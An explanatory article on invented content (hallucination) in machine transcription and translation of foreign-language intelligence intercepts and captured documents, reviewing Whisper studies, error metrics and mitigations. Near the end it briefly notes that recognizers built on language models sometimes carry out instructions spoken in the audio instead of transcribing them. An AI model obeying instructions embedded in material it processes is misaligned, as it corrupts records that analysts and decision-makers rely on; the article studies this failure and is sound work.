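# Invented content in machine transcription and translation of foreign-language intercepts and documents

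## From intercept or captured page to English report

Invented content, which the research literature calls hallucination, is wording in a machine-made transcript or translation that nothing in the source supports. It concerns military and intelligence services because they use software to turn foreign speech and documents into English text, often for analysts who do not know the original language. Some of the material consists of intercepts, which are communications such as phone calls, radio transmissions or messages that a service collects without the parties' knowledge. The rest comes from document exploitation, which means extracting intelligence from captured or seized papers, phones and drives. When the software fails, it may produce garble, which an analyst will probably distrust, or smooth, sensible English with no basis in the source.

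### The processing chain

When a phone call is in a language the analyst does not speak, the first step after collection is language identification, in which a person or program labels the recording as, say, Pashto rather than Dari. Speech recognition then turns the speech into text in the same language. Diarization divides the recording by speaker so that each word can be attributed to a voice, and speaker identification may match a voice to a known person. Machine translation turns the foreign text into English. Search or triage picks out the few items that deserve a person's time. Someone writes a short summary, called a gist, and whatever still looks important goes into a report for a commander or policymaker, who will normally see neither the recording nor the transcript.

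A captured page takes a similar route, but optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns an image of writing into text, replaces the speech recognizer. *Human-Language Technology in Your Future* (Kulman, 2006), addressed to staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that collects foreign communications, described most of these steps as separate tools at different stages of readiness. The order varies in practice. An analyst can search a foreign-language transcript for keywords before anyone translates it, or search the English translation afterward.

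Each step also uses the output of the one before it. A 2008 NSA document that The Intercept published from the Edward Snowden leak describes a tool for monitoring television news in six languages. A speech recognizer transcribed the broadcast, and a translation program put the transcript into English. If the recognizer added a phrase that nobody spoke, the program could translate it accurately, and a checker would have to compare the English with the recording, not just the transcript, to find the error.

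### What linguists did at each step

Before automation, linguists did this work by listening and reading. A linguist here means a person qualified in the source language who transcribes, translates or checks intercepts and documents. *NSA Linguists 'Panning for Gold'*, an internal NSA article from 2003, describes the routine. Linguists scanned dozens to hundreds of incoming intercepts a day, most of them unproductive. When they found something useful, they alerted the reporters (the staff who write the intelligence reports) at once, and might produce a full text, a gist or a translation. A senior linguist who knew the target's slang, culture and current circumstances then checked the text for accuracy. The polished version went to the reporters only after this check, and the reporters checked their own drafts with senior reporters and with the linguists who had handled the original.

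So at least two people who knew the language saw the words before a report went out. The article opens with three false alarms that show why this was needed. One translation warned that a bomb was about to explode, but the "bomb" was a water pump. A "newly discovered militia" had disbanded decades earlier, after its country became independent. A location that appeared on no map turned out to be a curse word. The author, who signs only as a Spanish linguist, does not name the languages, but Spanish *bomba* means both bomb and pump. The article does not mention machine translation, so these look like ordinary but serious human errors. In each case, though, the source contained a real word that somebody had misunderstood, and a better linguist could go back to it.

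According to the NSA's *Now You're Speaking My Language* (2004), the agency's director stated in April 2002 that its language work required level 3/3, where 3 means professional working proficiency. The older 2/2 standard was no longer enough.

Captured documents had their own checks. *FM 34-52*, a U.S. Army interrogation manual since replaced, required examiners to sort documents by urgency and report critical information immediately. Nobody could declare a document worthless until translation specialists at the highest interested command had examined it thoroughly. A translator might produce a full translation, an extract (a few paragraphs of a 600-page helicopter manual, for instance) or a summary. The manual allowed for linguists working outside their trained language. A Russian linguist might not be able to translate a Bulgarian document fully and accurately, but could probably give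 a usable summary. Each translation report also carried the translator's rank and full name, so readers with doubts knew whom to ask. The *Standing Operating Procedures* (2005) of the Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar, a US center for captured documents and media, added a step in which translators set a finished translation aside and then reviewed it, before a separate quality-control review.

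### Where machines do the work now

Automation at the NSA started with search. The agency's first large tool for finding keywords in recorded speech arrived in 2004, according to The Intercept, and let counterterrorism analysts search months of past traffic for words such as "detonator". Its successor, which the agency first introduced in Baghdad, was designed to handle one million "cuts" a day, a cut being a single piece of recorded voice traffic. A linguist in 2003 scanned "hundreds" of items a day. Even at 500 each, a generous reading, it would take 2,000 linguists to scan one million cuts a day, leaving them no time to translate.

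The NSA's *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept* (2006) described analysts as drowning and predicted that the volume of intercept would grow. Thomas Drake, a voice linguist by training who worked at the agency until 2008, told The Intercept, "There weren't enough ears." The remedy in the NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006) was software, still in development, that would process over 90 languages and let a single analyst sort through millions of cuts a day. The memo predicted that sites with no expertise in a language would send queries and get results in English. Another NSA article from that summer's series shows that analysts already had machine translation in over 70 languages. Its stated purpose was to show whether a text deserved careful translation by a language analyst.

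Twenty years on, public statements confirm the direction and say little about the details.

- In February 2026 CDO Magazine's *DoD CDAO's AI Language Initiative Speeds Mission Support at WHINSEC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office was deploying a platform from the translation company LILT across the Army, Navy and Air Force. It translates text, video and audio.
- In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Those projects included language translation, as The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relates from Politico's coverage.
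- In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI could let the agency "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* has him speaking of data in general, not of translation.

None of these officials said what share of foreign-language material analysts see only as machine output, which is the figure that would matter most here. Some of the numbers in circulation may also be old. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief credits the NSA with automated translation across more than 90 languages and the triage of millions of intercepts. That description is so close to the 2006 memo that it cannot safely be treated as a current measurement.

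*Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) reports a study of 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency. All had at least three months' experience of using machine translation to triage documents in languages they knew little or not at all. They read the English, mark each document as relevant or "nothing to report", and send the relevant ones to a human translator. Analysts throughout the US intelligence community have a translation platform for this purpose.

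### Why unreviewed output is tempting

The supply of linguists has not kept pace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), an essay that favors recruiting people over buying software, reports that in 2016 fewer than 500 members of all three British services held level 3 or higher. As of 2023, only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their target for basic language proficiency. Both figures are somewhat dated, and the essay says recent ones are hard to find. Training is also slow. *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (McCarter, 2026), a US Army officer's personal view, notes that the military's Arabic courses take 64 weeks each and that Africa has over 2,000 living languages. It proposes having a small group of linguists correct machine drafts.

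The official rule also keeps a person between the machine and the report. In *A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning* (2022), Martindale drew on 20 years of experience with machine translation in the US government and called reporting directly from machine output "not currently acceptable but tempting". It is tempting because it would let a service process more material, and because the output of neural systems, which learn from large collections of translated text, often looks good enough to use. Three years later Martindale and Carpuat described verification by an analyst who knows the language as the status quo, and their results support keeping it. Using output from one neural system, 12 of the analysts judged online comments in Persian. They identified whom a comment was about with nearly 80% accuracy, but whether it was for or against with only 70.5%.

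However, the rule covers only what the analyst passes on. When an analyst reads a machine translation and marks the document "nothing to report", no linguist looks at it. Services therefore already discard material on the basis of unreviewed machine output, and they do so more as their intake grows.

### Kinds of error

Suppose a caller says, in a language the analyst does not know, "My cousin is not coming to the market on Thursday." An omission leaves out part of what the caller said, a substitution replaces a right word with a wrong one, and an invention adds words that correspond to nothing the caller said.

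| Error | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| Omission | My cousin is coming to the market on Thursday. |
| Substitution | My cousin is not coming to the market on Tuesday. |
| Invention | My cousin is not coming to the market on Thursday because he has the weapons. |

All three are critical errors, meaning that they change what a reader would do, and all three read well. But omissions and substitutions tend to leave traces. A minute of talk that yields one line of text looks odd. A wrong word often doesn't fit its context, such as "bomb" in a conversation about irrigation, or conflicts with a correct rendering of the same word later in the text. Invented text frequently leaves no such trace, because the models that produce it generate words that fit the surrounding text. The reader sees a complete, grammatical statement with no puzzling word to look up or ask about.

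Martindale and Carpuat point out that older translation systems produced clumsy English, which could lead users to distrust them, while newer systems produce more fluent English but carry a greater risk of detached translations, fluent sentences whose meaning is unrelated to the source. A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge a translation only by how natural the English sounds and how well it fits the document and the wider situation, and so can catch an absurd invention but not a plausible one.

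Martindale's slides give an example in which an analyst cannot tell from the English alone which of two translations is right. The analyst is following a project called HIGH NOON. In one translation of a message, the writer wants lunch at noon. In the other, he is skipping lunch because "I have to brief HIGH NOON to the General". If the message is about the project, the first translation omits a lead, and if it is only about lunch, the second contains an invented one.

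Whether an invention or an omission does more harm depends on how the machine's text is used. If every promising item goes to a human translator, an invented lead wastes some of that person's time, whereas an omission can get a relevant document permanently discarded. Once people write reports straight from the machine's text, no translator checks it first, and the weapons in the example are reported as intelligence. Small errors also matter more in reporting. In Martindale's analysis, a wrong number has no effect on scanning but a big effect on the accuracy of a report.

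### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition barely registers any of this. To compute it, an evaluator needs a reference, a correct human transcript of the same recording. Scoring software lines up the machine's transcript with the reference and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N as the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

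WER = (S + D + I) / N

In the ten-word sentence about the cousin, the missing "not" and the wrong day each give an error rate of 1/10, or 10%. The five words "because he has the weapons" give 5/10, or 50%, which looks alarming. But evaluators score whole recordings and large test sets. In a call whose reference runs to 1,000 words, the same five words add 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

A recognizer that makes 105 trivial mistakes on that call, such as dropping fillers or writing "a" for "the", scores 10.5%. So does one that makes 100 trivial mistakes and adds the weapons. The formula gives every word the same weight, so a low rate shows that a transcript is mostly right but not whether the remaining errors are harmless.

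An evaluator also can't identify invented content from the insertions alone. The scoring software aligns the machine transcript with a reference transcript using the fewest edits, so an invented phrase that replaces real speech counts largely as substitutions, while a harmless repeated "yes, yes" counts as an insertion. To find invented content in a test, someone has to check the errors against the audio. A fresh intercept can't even be scored until a linguist has transcribed the call to provide a reference.

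## Why models write words that are not in the source

Most current speech recognizers, translation systems and page-reading models produce text in the same way. An encoder converts the source (audio, a foreign sentence or an image of a page) into lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the output one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the encoder's numbers and the text already written. It adds a likely entry to the text and repeats the step until it produces an end marker.

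Call the source x and the output words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of a whole transcript or translation is then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

or, in short form,

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y<ₜ, x)

where y<ₜ means all the words before word t. Remove x, and the formula describes an ordinary language model, which predicts text from text alone. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, call its decoder "an audio-conditional language model".

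Sometimes the input x carries little information because static covers the voice, a stain covers the page or the caller has stopped talking. The probabilities then drift toward those of an ordinary language model. They still add up to one, so some entry is always the most probable. Unless that entry is the end marker, the decoder keeps producing text that is as fluent as any other output.

How much information the decoder gets from a recording depends on the model's training as well as the quality of the audio. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, but most of its languages had less than 1,000 hours each. The decoder may get no more information from a clear recording in one of those languages than from a noisy one in English.

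### Prior and evidence

A model can write the wrong phrase even when the sound favors the right one. In a simplified example, a caller says "meet at the marker", and the recognizer has to choose between that and "meet at the market". Based on its training text alone, the recognizer gives the common "market" phrase a probability of 0.6 and the rare "marker" phrase 0.05. These probabilities are called priors. The audio adds evidence, measured as how many times better the sound fits one phrase than the other. Each phrase's score is its prior multiplied by the evidence for it, so "market" scores higher unless the sound fits "marker" at least 12 times better.

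| Recording | "market" | "marker" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: sound favors "marker" 20 to 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | "marker" wins, 5 to 3 |
| Noisy: sound favors "marker" 2 to 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | "market" wins, 6 to 1 |
| No speech: sound favors neither | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | "market" wins, 12 to 1 |

The model chooses the rare phrase only if the sound favors it by more than 12 to 1. If nobody spoke and the transcript still mentions a meeting at the market, the model has invented words rather than substituted one phrase for another.

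The example ignores every other phrase, which together hold the remaining 0.35 of the prior. It also keeps the acoustic evidence separate from the prior, much as many older recognizers did when they combined the scores of an acoustic model and a language model. A modern encoder-decoder model has a single probability shaped by both, and nobody can simply read the prior off it. But it should still err in the same direction, which is bad for intelligence work because the unusual phrase is often the one that matters.

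Experiments support this account. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, induced invented words by adding random noise to recordings. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, examined a small recognizer's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The weight on the audio grew in the deeper layers for correct words, whereas almost all the weight fell on text in every layer for invented words. That alone is only a correlation, but they also rebuilt the model with a component that tracks the timing of sounds and extra layers that draw only on the audio, and inserted words fell from 3.69% of the reference to 0.74%.

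An invented word also affects the words that follow, because it becomes part of y<ₜ. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview recording in which a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper transcribed roughly that and then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." A month later, the same audio produced a different continuation, about dipping sticks in egg wash. The recording contained no recipe, but the words already written looked like the start of one. Invented text tends to stay on topic because the model bases each new word partly on the words it has already written.

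### Training text that does not match the audio

OpenAI built Whisper's training set from audio that already had transcripts on the internet. Engineers call this weak supervision because the transcripts are not guaranteed to be correct. Radford and colleagues filtered out text that looked machine-generated, trained an initial model, and then inspected by hand the large data sources on which it made the most errors. They found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. When a transcript contains words that nobody speaks in the clip, training on it pushes the model toward inventing text.

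Evidence from early versions of Whisper comes close to proving that training data can make a model invent words. These versions wrote plausible names for the people speaking, and the names were almost always wrong. Many web transcripts label their speakers, so training had rewarded names even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals one. When Radford and colleagues briefly trained the model on transcripts without such labels, the behavior disappeared. An invented speaker name would be about as harmful as any error in an intercept transcript.

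The evidence that whole invented sentences come from training data is more circumstantial. When one of Koenecke and colleagues' speakers, retelling Cinderella, trailed off after the prince's dance, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!", a phrase that suits the end of an online video better than an interview. Such phrases are better evidence than the press reports, also cited in the paper, that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube for training GPT-4. Those reports concern the use of Whisper's output and are weak evidence about its own training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can search that data for the phrases, so the link to online videos remains a strong hypothesis.

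Labeling errors can affect most of a language's training data. Whisper's data supposedly included 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Russian. Most of it was English speech with English captions, which the language-identification software had mislabeled as Welsh. Whisper translated Welsh much worse than that quantity of data would predict. A service that picks a model by its advertised hours of training data could therefore overestimate how well the model handles a language.

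### Writing nothing

The correct transcript of silence or engine noise is empty. OpenAI included stretches without speech in Whisper's training data, though it sampled them less often than stretches with speech, and trained the model to mark them with a special no-speech token. The weakness is in how the model uses that token. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that the same decoder both writes the text and supplies the evidence for rejecting it, so no independent detector checks whether anyone spoke.

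Radford and colleagues found Whisper's no-speech probability unreliable on its own. Their rule treats a segment as silent only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the words is below −1, which corresponds to a typical word probability of about 37%. A stock phrase can easily score higher than that, so Whisper can rate a segment as probably silent and still keep an invented sentence.

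Training can teach a model to write nothing when a clip contains no speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) retrained a small part of Whisper's decoder on 105 hours of noise, with each clip paired with an empty transcript. Before the retraining, the model wrote text for nearly every clip in a set of city noises; afterward it did so for 15.51%. Its word error rate on clean read speech rose only slightly, from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they retrained the whole decoder on noise, the model almost stopped inventing text, but its error rate on real speech rose to 100%, which made it useless for transcription.

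Other developers now include noise in the training data from the start. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, describes a recognizer whose training data includes 1,000 hours of pure noise.

### Thirty-second windows and repetition loops

Whisper can process only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so software has to split a ten-minute call into at least 20 windows. The usual setup feeds the text from one window into the next as context to keep the transcript consistent. The term y<ₜ in the formula then includes words from audio that is no longer in the model's input.

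Using earlier text as context helps when that text is right. In Radford and colleagues' tests on long recordings, it cut the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%. On clips from a late-night comedy show, full of uncommon words, it raised the rate from 4.61% to 6.16%. Mistakes can also carry over. If Whisper invents a place name in the second minute of a call, the name becomes more likely in the third, and an analyst could reasonably take the repetition as confirmation.

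Users can turn off the carry-over. According to expertspec's *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*, from a third-party program with Whisper's settings, doing so may make the text less consistent from window to window, but the model is less likely to get stuck in a loop.

In a loop, the decoder keeps repeating a phrase. Once the phrase has appeared two or three times, the text so far makes another repetition very likely, and weak audio cannot break the pattern. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker with an Indian accent read a sentence about an unpopular officer named Boyd. Whisper wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of", which no analyst would report.

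The usual remedy for loops may do more harm than the loops. Repetitive text compresses well, so Whisper's software compresses each output and rejects it if the compression ratio is above 2.4. It also rejects text with a low average probability. After a rejection, it tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, in steps from 0 up to 1.0. The GDELT Project, which ran experiments with Whisper, quotes the developers as saying that these retries are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. The software may therefore replace an obvious failure with a fluent one, and nothing in the finished text shows that this happened.

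Koenecke and colleagues were puzzled that Whisper's inventions changed from run to run, even though they had left the temperature at its default of 0, which should give nearly identical results each time. They suggested that Whisper might rely too heavily on language modeling. The retries are probably a simpler explanation, since the difficult segments would have failed the checks and been retried with random sampling.

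### Older systems

Many earlier recognizers use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which is still common in commercial products. A CTC model divides the audio into short frames and gives each frame a character, a word piece or a blank. Its formula is

p(a | x) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | x)

where aₜ is the label for frame t. There is no y<ₜ, so the model cannot continue a sentence just because it has started one, and the blank gives it a routine way to write nothing. On the city noises that drew text from Whisper almost every time, a CTC model that Wang and colleagues tested wrote something for 13.52% of clips. Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of the audio in recordings of read English. The words that their CTC model added were mostly phonetic garble, while 86% of those added by a small version of Whisper belonged to loops.

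These designs can invent fluent text, but they seem to do so rarely. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 recordings, many of them degraded, through a CTC model and a transducer, a related design that, unlike CTC, uses its earlier output. They had another AI model judge the transcripts that shared no four-word sequence with the reference. It confirmed one fluent invention from the CTC model and eight from the transducer, though the screening probably missed more. In one of the eight, the transducer turned a remark about birds resembling dinosaurs into one about "her" and a "diamond sword".

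Older OCR programs also made errors that were easy to see. They matched shapes to characters, so a blurred "the market" might come out as "tbe rnarket". Some used dictionaries to repair such words, which gave them a weak prior about what the text should say. Vision-language models, which read a page by generating its text, have a much stronger prior. Yan and colleagues note that vision researchers have likewise traced invented objects in image descriptions to an over-reliance on text. Machine translation also went from clumsy output to fluent output that is occasionally detached from its source.

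None of this is a good argument for going back to older recognizers. On one set of English recordings, Ginjala and colleagues measured a word error rate of 32.15% for the CTC model and 7.79% for the largest Whisper model. The older failures were easy to see partly because there were so many, and an analyst searching the garbled text for a keyword would miss a great deal. It is more promising to run an older recognizer alongside a modern one and look closely wherever the modern one produces a sentence and the older one produces nothing.

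### Where the fault lies inside the model

Some experiments suggest that the decoder is a source of invented text. Wang and colleagues switched off Whisper's attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, at one position at a time across the decoder. Switching off 12 of the 20 positions, each on its own, increased invention. Switching off three positions together cut the share of noise clips that produced text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but it also made recognition of real speech worse. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala greatly reduced invention by editing the decoder's internal states, but the strongest setting rejected 9.69% of real speech samples in one test set as silence.

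In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs in Whisper's encoder that the model was about to invent text, and these signs were clearer in the deeper layers. By adjusting the encoder's output, they reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%. This suggests that the encoder's output often marks a clip as unusual, and that the decoder writes a sentence anyway.

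Sayed and colleagues distinguish a loss of grounding, in which the audio no longer constrains a recognizer's output, from fluent invention. When they bypassed the last stage of the encoder, both of their models lost their grounding almost completely, yet none of the 354 outputs judged across their experiments was a fluent invention. The outputs were mostly garble or loops. On this view, a loss of grounding is necessary for invention but not sufficient, and they leave open where natural inventions begin. Whisper is built differently from their models, and its stronger decoder may well be what produces fluent inventions once grounding is lost, but nobody has shown this directly.

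Pauses explain invented text less well than is often claimed. Koenecke and colleagues proposed that long gaps in speech trigger it. In recordings with invented text, 29% of the running time had no voice, compared with 26% in the rest. The difference is real, but too small for an analyst to use in deciding which calls to distrust.

Most of the work on Whisper's internals uses clips with no speech in them, because any text Whisper produces from them is invented, which makes scoring easy. In an intercept, a false clause in the middle of real conversation is more worrying. It may have the same cause, but there is less evidence for that.

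### Recognizers built on large language models

Newer recognizers replace Whisper's decoder with a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. A speech encoder, often Whisper's own, processes the audio, a connector compresses the result, and the language model writes the transcript. The formula is the same except that it has an additional input besides x, an instruction such as a request to transcribe. Because the language model has a much stronger prior than Whisper's decoder, one might expect it to invent more.

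The results so far are mixed. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of the audio in their recordings, the small Whisper model added 51,797 words. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on a language model, added 1,353, only 3% of them in loops. Two Granite models, which compress the audio heavily before passing it to the language model, added 7,689 and 10,187 words, about half of them in loops. How much of the sound reaches the language model may therefore matter more than the model's size. The tests covered only English read aloud, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of design and training data.

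Counts of added words also miss much of the invented text that fills a silenced gap, because scoring mostly counts it as substitutions. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B still had a word error rate of 33.9% on the silenced recordings. An intelligence service would want to know how much of that error was fluent text replacing the silenced words, which the insertion figures don't show.

Yan and colleagues report that invention gets worse as the language model grows, but their figures are hard to interpret. The invention rate rose from 8.69% with a model of 135 million parameters to 12.76% with one of 1.7 billion, while the word error rate fell. The paper defines the invention rate as a share of all reference words, yet the smaller model's insertions of every kind total only 0.74% of those words. The rate is more likely a share of the insertions, in which case it could rise while the number of inventions fell.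 The largest models tested had 1.7 billion parameters in this study and 8 billion in the one by Ginjala and colleagues, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

The newer design has its own failures. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) tests four such systems and lists unintended translation, unsupported repetition, large deletions and the execution of instructions. In the last case, the recognizer carries out a spoken request when it should only transcribe it. A request from one speaker to another on an intercepted call could therefore change what the transcript contains.

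## Transcribing speech: what recognizers have been shown to invent

Published rates of invention for a single recognizer, Whisper large-v3, range from 0.01% to 100% of recordings. The studies used different recordings and counted different things.

### The 2023 test of Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 English recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. Each was about one sentence long and lasted 10 seconds on average. The researchers picked out recordings where the two runs gave clearly different text and Whisper had written more words than the human transcript contained. They checked these by hand and found inventions in 187, or 1.4% of all the recordings. This method would miss an invention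 that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

Those 187 recordings yielded 312 transcripts with invented text over the two runs, and the researchers judged 38% of the 312 harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as invented web links, in 8%. The made-up names and relationships should worry an intelligence service most. One speaker mentioned being taken care of by three guys. Whisper's transcript named two of the men and added an uncle who led some "related units" and the sentence "So I was able to command the inmates." In a militia's phone traffic, that would look like evidence of who belonged to the group and who led it.

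Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other traits. Non-vocal stretches, with no voice or only a very faint one, made up 41% of the aphasia group's recording time and 15% of the control group's. In a regression, a larger share of non-vocal time was associated with more invention, but the number of words spoken mattered at least as much. By the regression's coefficients, going from 15% to 41% non-vocal time raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%.

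Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable inventions on the 187 recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The evidence doesn't establish this, because they had chosen those recordings for Whisper's failures, and another recognizer might fail on different ones.

When the researchers re-ran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 produced inventions. This looks like a real improvement rather than luck, since 312 of the 374 transcripts from the spring had contained inventions. The researchers credit OpenAI's late-November update. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one new invention.

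### What users told the Associated Press

In an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) collected much higher figures from users and developers. A University of Michigan researcher said he found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. A machine learning engineer reported it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer reported it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are personal reports, not measured rates. Schellmann also co-authored *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

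The reports don't necessarily conflict with the 1.4%, because a meeting is much longer than a sentence. Suppose each 10-second piece of a call has a 1.4% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others. A ten-minute call has 60 pieces, and the chance of at least one invention is

1 − 0.986⁶⁰ ≈ 57%

For an hour-long recording it is over 99%, so a rate that seems negligible per sentence can affect most of the calls on an analyst's list.

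OpenAI told the reporters that it studies how to reduce inventions and uses such findings in its updates. It had already advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Burke and Schellmann also report that Nabla, a medical transcription company, erases the original audio to protect patients' data. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." An intelligence service that kept transcripts longer than recordings would also lose the means to check them.

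### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of animal noises, machinery, weather, artificial noise and silence. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

Much of this text was repetitive. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others were subtitle credits, which fits the suspicion that Whisper learned them from online videos. An analyst would recognize a subtitle credit as junk but would find it harder to dismiss "I'm not sure what I'm doing here," which Whisper produced for roughly 650 files in which nobody spoke.

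The researchers turned the list into a filter that first deletes loops, then removes any listed phrases from the transcript. To stay on the list, a phrase had to appear more than four times in the tests and be improbable in ordinary English, with a log probability below −10 in a separate language model. The filter does not remove "thank you", the most common invention, because people really say it and it therefore fails the second test.

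This kind of filter can catch only phrases that someone has already seen. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one from a small set of sounds and tested it on others. On city noises, it cut the share of clips with invented text only from 76.08% to 75.41%. A longer list would catch more. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, merged four public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thanks for watching". On real recordings without speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on this list.

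But a longer list will delete more genuine speech. Zolkepli found that about a fifth of outputs on clips with speech also matched the list, and concluded that such a list works only after something else has established that nobody is speaking. A list also won't catch inventions such as the uncle, which no list would include. For intercepts, it seems safer to mark matching phrases than to remove them.

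### Why the published rates disagree

Barański and colleagues' 40.3% is one of the lower figures for Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech.

| Researchers | Audio | What counts as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | Text that remains after Whisper's no-speech check | 21.35% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, noise and silence | Words or numbers | 40.3% |
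| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City noises | Text that remains after Whisper's no-speech check | 76.08% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Mixed non-speech clips | Text | 86.88% |
| Zolkepli | Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | Words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | Any output, even a lone full stop | 100% |

The two sets of everyday sounds came from the same public library, but the rates are 21% and 90%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala let Whisper discard segments that it rated as probably silent. Zolkepli used simple decoding and switched off the retries at higher temperatures, so his figures are closer to what the bare model does. The two studies also used different clips. The gap on city noises between Wang and colleagues' 99.97% and the other figure of 76.08% probably has much the same cause. Each figure is correct for its own setup, so a service can use only the one whose setup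 resembles its own.

The choice of recordings matters more than the counting rule. Zolkepli also searched ordinary speech collections for two signs of invented text: a word or fragment repeated six or more times in a row, and words where a speech detector found no voice. Large-v3 produced one or the other in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut audio from online videos, in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and in 0.01% of clips of carefully prepared read speech. The rate for GigaSpeech, which also draws on online video, was only 0.41% because its makers had cut the clips to fit the speech. A vendor that tests on carefully prepared clips will therefore report a very low rate in good faith.

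These signs miss a false clause in the middle of real speech. To find those, somebody has to listen.

### Newer recognizers on real speech

In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), ten paid annotators compared the output of seven recognizers with 3,611 clips from English-language company earnings calls and marked any text that matched nothing in the audio. The recognizers were four versions of OpenAI's Whisper, two of Nvidia's Canary, and Nvidia's Parakeet. All seven invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips depending on the recognizer, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models.

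The rates are high because the researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed. The clips came from 57,390 segments, and annotators marked errors, nearly all of them inventions, in 858 of large-v3's transcripts. Even if large-v3 invented nothing in the unchecked segments, its rate across all the segments would be 1.5%, which is a floor for ordinary use and about the same as the rate in the 2023 test.

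Most of these inventions were small. Ten stock phrases per recognizer, such as "okay" and "thank you", accounted for an average of 55% of them. But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to rate severity, classified more than a quarter of every recognizer's inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed the speaker's meaning. Some occurred in clips with a word error rate of only 6.25%.

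The transducer Parakeet invented text in 33.7% of the clips in HALAS, whereas Sayed and colleagues found fluent invention to be rare in the one transducer they tested. They allow for about 28 inventions that their screening missed, which would bring that transducer's rate to roughly 0.4% of some 10,000 recordings. The rates differ mostly because the two studies defined invention differently and selected their recordings differently. Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent passages that were substantially off the topic, while HALAS counted even a stray "okay". The ten phrases Parakeet invented most often made up 83% of its inventions.

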